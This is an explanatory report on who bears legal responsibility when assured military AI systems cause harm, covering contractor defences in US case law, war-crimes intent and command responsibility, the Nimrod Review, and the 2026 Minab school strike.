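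An "any lawful use" clause lets the buyer decide how to use a system, but it does not provide evidence that the system works for every lawful use. For example, a supplier may have tested a language model for summarising intelligence reports. If a command then uses the model to rank targets, the contract allows it and the use may be lawful, but the assurance record covers a different task. A department that insists on deciding every use for itself therefore also takes on the job of checking whether the system is fit for each one.

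## Who answers when an assured military system causes harm

When a military AI system with a complete assurance record kills the wrong people, blame could fall on the company that supplied it, the people who used it, or the state they serve. All three have protections that their civilian counterparts lack. A patient can sue a hospital over a missed stroke, but the United States is immune in its own courts for most of what its forces do in combat, and some of that protection extends to its suppliers.

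### The government contractor defence

The main rule for American suppliers comes from a lawsuit over a helicopter crash. In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter went down off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards, against the pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

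In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved specifications that were reasonably precise
2. the supplier delivered equipment that met them
3. the supplier told the government about any danger that it knew of and the government did not

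It sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky failed this test.

The defence is based on the government's own immunity for discretionary decisions, which protected the FAA in *Varig*. The first two conditions ensure that an official, not just the supplier, considered the design feature. Without the third, suppliers would have a reason to keep quiet about dangers, since disclosing them might lose the contract and silence would carry no risk.

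Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that the official's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from someone who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. His objection applies to any assurance process in which officials sign off on evidence they have not examined.

### Applying the defence to a learned model

An AI supplier will probably find the first condition the hardest to meet. The court gave two examples of suppliers that would remain liable. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law. If the government orders a stock helicopter by its model number, it has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens.

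The vehicle-spotting software in the hypothetical military purchase resembles the air conditioner. Its contract might require it to detect 95% of armoured vehicles on stated terrain and wrongly flag no more than 1% of civilian ones. If it mistook a bus with a loaded roof rack for a rocket launcher, no official would have chosen that error, and a claim that the supplier should have trained it on more pictures of buses would not conflict with anything the government ordered. A commercial language model that the Pentagon licenses unchanged is closer to the stock helicopter.

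After Hurricane Katrina, flooded residents of New Orleans sued an engineering company that had worked for the Army Corps of Engineers. The Fifth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, rejected the company's government contractor defence and let the case proceed because the specifications for the work were not reasonably precise.

An AI supplier could improve its legal position by asking officials to approve more of the design, such as the labelling rules, the test set and the confidence score at which the software raises an alert. If officials deliberately chose a low score, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer launchers, a claim challenging that choice would probably fail. But officials cannot approve what the model has learned from its data if neither they nor the supplier know what it has learned.

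The second condition, conformity, looks easier to meet because the specification is a rate. If the specification allows software to wrongly flag 1% of civilian vehicles, the software can wrongly flag a bus and still conform. However, it may not conform if its error rate in the specified conditions is 5%, or if the supplier has installed a retrained version that nobody accepted. Corrupted labels in the training data might count as a manufacturing defect instead of a design defect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have had to work out whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects. A product that differs from its approved design will usually fail the conformity condition anyway.

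The third condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. The court rejected a stricter version partly because a supplier that took part in the design would have been at risk "unless it identifies all design defects". A supplier that tests less therefore has less to disclose, which is also a weakness of the RISE Act. The Pentagon can counter this by requiring tests in the contract. If it requires separate error rates for buses, lorries and ambulances, the supplier has to measure each rate and disclose any dangers it finds.

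### Combat claims: Koohi and Hencely

*Boyle* arose from a training accident. Claims arising from combat face another obstacle, which appeals courts developed from a case about an early computerised weapon system.

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A US Navy inquiry found that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards the ship.

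Relatives sued the United States for negligence and companies that helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, for design defects. In *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit accepted that courts can hear claims for damages over military operations, but dismissed both sets of claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act, through which the government consents to certain lawsuits, excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war. The court applied this exclusion to an undeclared war, and said it made no difference "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly".

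Although the companies had no sovereign immunity of their own, the judges held that the combat exclusion displaced the claims against them. Armed forces owe no duty of care in tort to the people against whom they direct force, and the judges reasoned that making the manufacturers pay would create such a duty indirectly. Under this approach, a supplier does not have to satisfy any of the *Boyle* conditions, so the quality of its assurance is irrelevant.

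Other appeals courts later extended similar protection to contractors that provide services in war zones. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In November 2016 a Taliban operative who worked under Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it had let the man check out tools he did not need and walk around the base unescorted, contrary to its contract and the base's rules.

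Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor. The lower courts dismissed his claims because the claims arose from combat activities under military command. In April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed them, six to three. Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the exact conduct the lawsuit challenges. Fluor's contract was like the one for the air conditioner. Even in a war zone, the federal interest could displace a claim only if the contractor's conduct could fairly count as the military's own.

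Justice Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves no room for state law in combat operations. He expected Fluor to blame the military for letting a former Taliban member work on the base, which could force commanders to defend wartime decisions to a jury. A trial over targeting software would make this problem worse, since the evidence would include how the military picks its targets.

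The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned the tests of several appeals courts and that Congress could restore broader protection by law. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*. The outcome in *Koohi* may still hold where a lawsuit in substance challenges the decision to fire, but it is harder to defend where the lawsuit challenges a software flaw the military did not request.

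According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), plaintiffs can now proceed by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the contractor did. Plaintiffs suing an AI supplier would naturally look for that gap in the assurance record. A supplier that skipped a test the contract required is in much the same position as Fluor. Suppliers have a much better defence if their software performed exactly as the Pentagon accepted it and the user chose to fire.

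### What prosecutors have to prove

Commanders and operators are more likely to face a criminal investigation or military discipline than a claim for damages. Carelessness alone is not usually a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. War crimes under the statute include intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind.

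An officer who strikes a bus because the software labelled it an armoured vehicle, and who believes the label, has therefore not intentionally attacked civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was somewhat stricter and accepted that recklessness could be enough. On that view, an officer who knew the label was quite likely to be wrong and fired anyway could be guilty.

*Command responsibility* makes superiors answer for crimes committed by their forces. Under the Rome Statute, a commander is liable only if they had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, but the forces must still have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that command responsibility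 would not apply in most cases involving fully autonomous weapons, because a machine has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, and a commander cannot punish it.

This difficulty also arises with human error. If a tired analyst had mislabelled the bus, the officer who believed the analyst would have the same defence, and the analyst would not be a war criminal either, because the law of war has never treated honest mistakes as crimes. But software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets before anybody notices, so a rule that excuses individual errors may allow far more harm than its drafters expected.

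Military law can punish less serious faults. American forces can charge people with dereliction of duty, and British service law makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because, it said, those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

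The supplier's staff would be even harder to prosecute. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) asks who bears responsibility when private designers shape the conditions for using force long before a battle. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who chose poor training data would not meet that condition.

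### When it is reasonable to rely on an assured system

Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A passed assurance process is part of that information and can support a commander's claim to have acted reasonably, but only for the system version, task and operating domain that the assessor examined.

The vehicle-spotting software described earlier is right about 99% of its alerts on open ground but only about half of them in a town. A commander who knows this and orders strikes in the town based on the alerts alone is taking an obvious risk with civilians' lives. If nobody told the commander the figures, the commander has a much better defence, and the fault lies with whoever handed over the software without explaining its limits. The handover documents that JSP 936 requires could therefore become evidence at a court martial.

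An assurance record also cannot replace checking a particular target. It describes how the software performs on average, but the attacker has a duty to verify each building or vehicle. A good average doesn't show whether a building has become a school since the last satellite picture. If staff can get a recent picture within minutes, it is difficult to excuse not asking for one by pointing to a certificate.

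How much an operator can check depends on decisions made higher up. An operator who has to review 60 recommendations an hour has one minute for each, and may see only a label and a confidence score. If the assurance case relied on the operator checking the source images, a commander who set that pace removed the safeguard.

### Why victims seldom have a court

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and the 1977 protocol that contains Article 36, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. It is responsible even if nobody identifies the guilty individual, and it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier. A state that has broken the law of war owes compensation.

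Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on attacking civilians if its commander reasonably but mistakenly believed that the target was military. If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, evidence that the system was carefully assured helps the state, but the state would also have to show that it took the required precautions before the particular attack.

For victims, the bigger problem is finding somewhere to bring a claim:

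- **International courts.** The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent.
- **Courts in the victims' country.** In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the ICJ held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity for what its armed forces did there during the Second World War, however serious the crimes.
- **Courts in the attacking state.** Domestic law often excludes claims over combat, as in *Koohi*.

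The families of those killed on Flight 655 received money because Iran pursued the matter for them. Iran took the United States to the ICJ in 1989 and set out its case in its *Memorial* (1990). The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the attack and before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. By then, no American sailor had been disciplined for the attack.

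Some scholars want victims to be compensated without relying on diplomacy or proof of fault. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* argues for a limited form of strict liability for harm from these weapons. Families would not have to prove whether the sensor, the training data or the commander had failed, which they have almost no means of doing. But states would have to agree to pay, and those that use these weapons most have the least reason to agree. Compensation would also not establish who made the mistake. To find that out, victims and the public usually depend on the state's willingness to investigate itself.

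### The Nimrod Review

Britain carried out an unusually thorough investigation of this kind after losing one of its own aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could reach Kandahar airfield, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely explanation is that fuel escaped during or after the refuelling, entered a compartment near the base of the right wing, and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. Part of the pipework dated from the original design and part from a modification in the 1970s, and the RAF had added mid-air refuelling in the 1980s. Nobody had recognised the danger these changes created together.

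The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, prepared most of it between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed the work and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of the ministry, was the independent adviser. The government later asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out what had gone wrong. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

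All three organisations failed in different ways. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer this at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ's staff supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's project team gave the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, then dealt with the outstanding hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. The hazard log included a fire in the compartment where this one probably started, but its likelihood was rated improbable.

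These failures stemmed from a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. Some NHS safety officers reasoned the same way about their older software. People who already believe a system is safe have little reason to read the evidence, so preparing the Nimrod safety case became a matter of completing documents. An assessor who checked only whether the process was complete would have found a report, a hazard log, an independent adviser and a signature.

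Haddon-Cave criticised the organisations and ten named individuals: five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. He named people only if he thought their conduct had fallen well below what was reasonable to expect of someone in their position at the time. He blamed senior leaders as well as the engineers who had filled in the hazard log. Two of the ten were retired officers of the highest ranks, whom he held responsible for reorganisations and cost cuts that had distracted the ministry from airworthiness.

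Naming people in a review can end their careers without the safeguards that defendants have in court. But blaming only "the system" would have let every participant point to somebody else's check, which is how the safety case had passed. The ministry had already admitted liability and promised the families compensation, and no court convicted anyone over the loss.

### Duty holders

Haddon-Cave found that responsibility for airworthiness had become so widely spread that it was hard to say who held it. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within defence, and a chain of *duty holders* with personal responsibility for risks to life from flying. The chain has three levels, typically the commander of an air station, a more senior commander responsible for the type of operation, and the head of the service. Each must ensure that the risk is tolerable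 and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do so must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

Under the duty holder system, the person who owns the risk has authority over the activity. The Nimrod project team could accept a document but did not command the crews who would fly with the risk. A duty holder can ground the aircraft, and so has a reason to ask whether anyone has read the hazard log.

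A duty holder for a fleet of drones with learned vision software would have the same authority but less ability to judge the evidence. An experienced aviator can understand why fuel should not touch a hot pipe, but has to rely on specialists to judge whether a retrained model still recognises power lines, and may receive a new version every month. The duty is fair only if the ministry also provides independent experts and enough time to consult them.

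The arrangement also grew out of accidents that killed service personnel, and it covers the danger an aircraft poses to its crew, other aircraft and people below. It does not by itself make a named officer answer to the families of foreign civilians when software recommends the wrong target, although JSP 936 requires the ministry to identify who is accountable for each use of AI.

### The school in Minab

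On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab, according to an investigation cited in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, while a UN fact-finding mission reported 157.

The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. American officials had incorrect intelligence and thought the building was an arms depot, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several news reports, summarised by Just Security, say that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to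 outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Later reports suggest that staff had chances to catch the error. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the people choosing targets missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange information (cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency" (cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

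AI's role is less certain. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information.

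Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's article appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

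These accounts are compatible. If the database still listed the building as military, software that ranked targets from the database could have recommended it without malfunctioning. People who trusted the recommendation could then have skipped the check that would have revealed the school. No official finding has established that this happened, or whether anyone had assured Maven for use with years-old intelligence.

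In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby compound caused the damage. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The administration has neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings. The Pentagon began a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July it had published no results, and the military had also delayed an intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN.

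The families have few legal options. The combat exclusion would almost certainly defeat a claim against the US government. If they sued a software supplier, they would have to get around *Koohi* by showing that the company had departed from what the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon holds most of the evidence for that. Neither country has joined the ICC. Iran's case over Flight 655 relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship that the United States has since ended.

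An individual prosecution would depend on what each person knew. Officers who believed that the building was an arms depot did not intend to attack children. But if CNN's sources are right, somebody decided to bypass warnings that the intelligence was old, and that decision matters more in assigning blame than whether a person or a program first put the building on the list. A review like Haddon-Cave's would establish who made that decision, what they had been told and who had set the pace of their work.

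US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An AI check might well have caught the outdated entry for Minab. Whoever approves such a tool will need evidence that it can recognise a new wall around a school, and that staff will stop a strike when it detects one.
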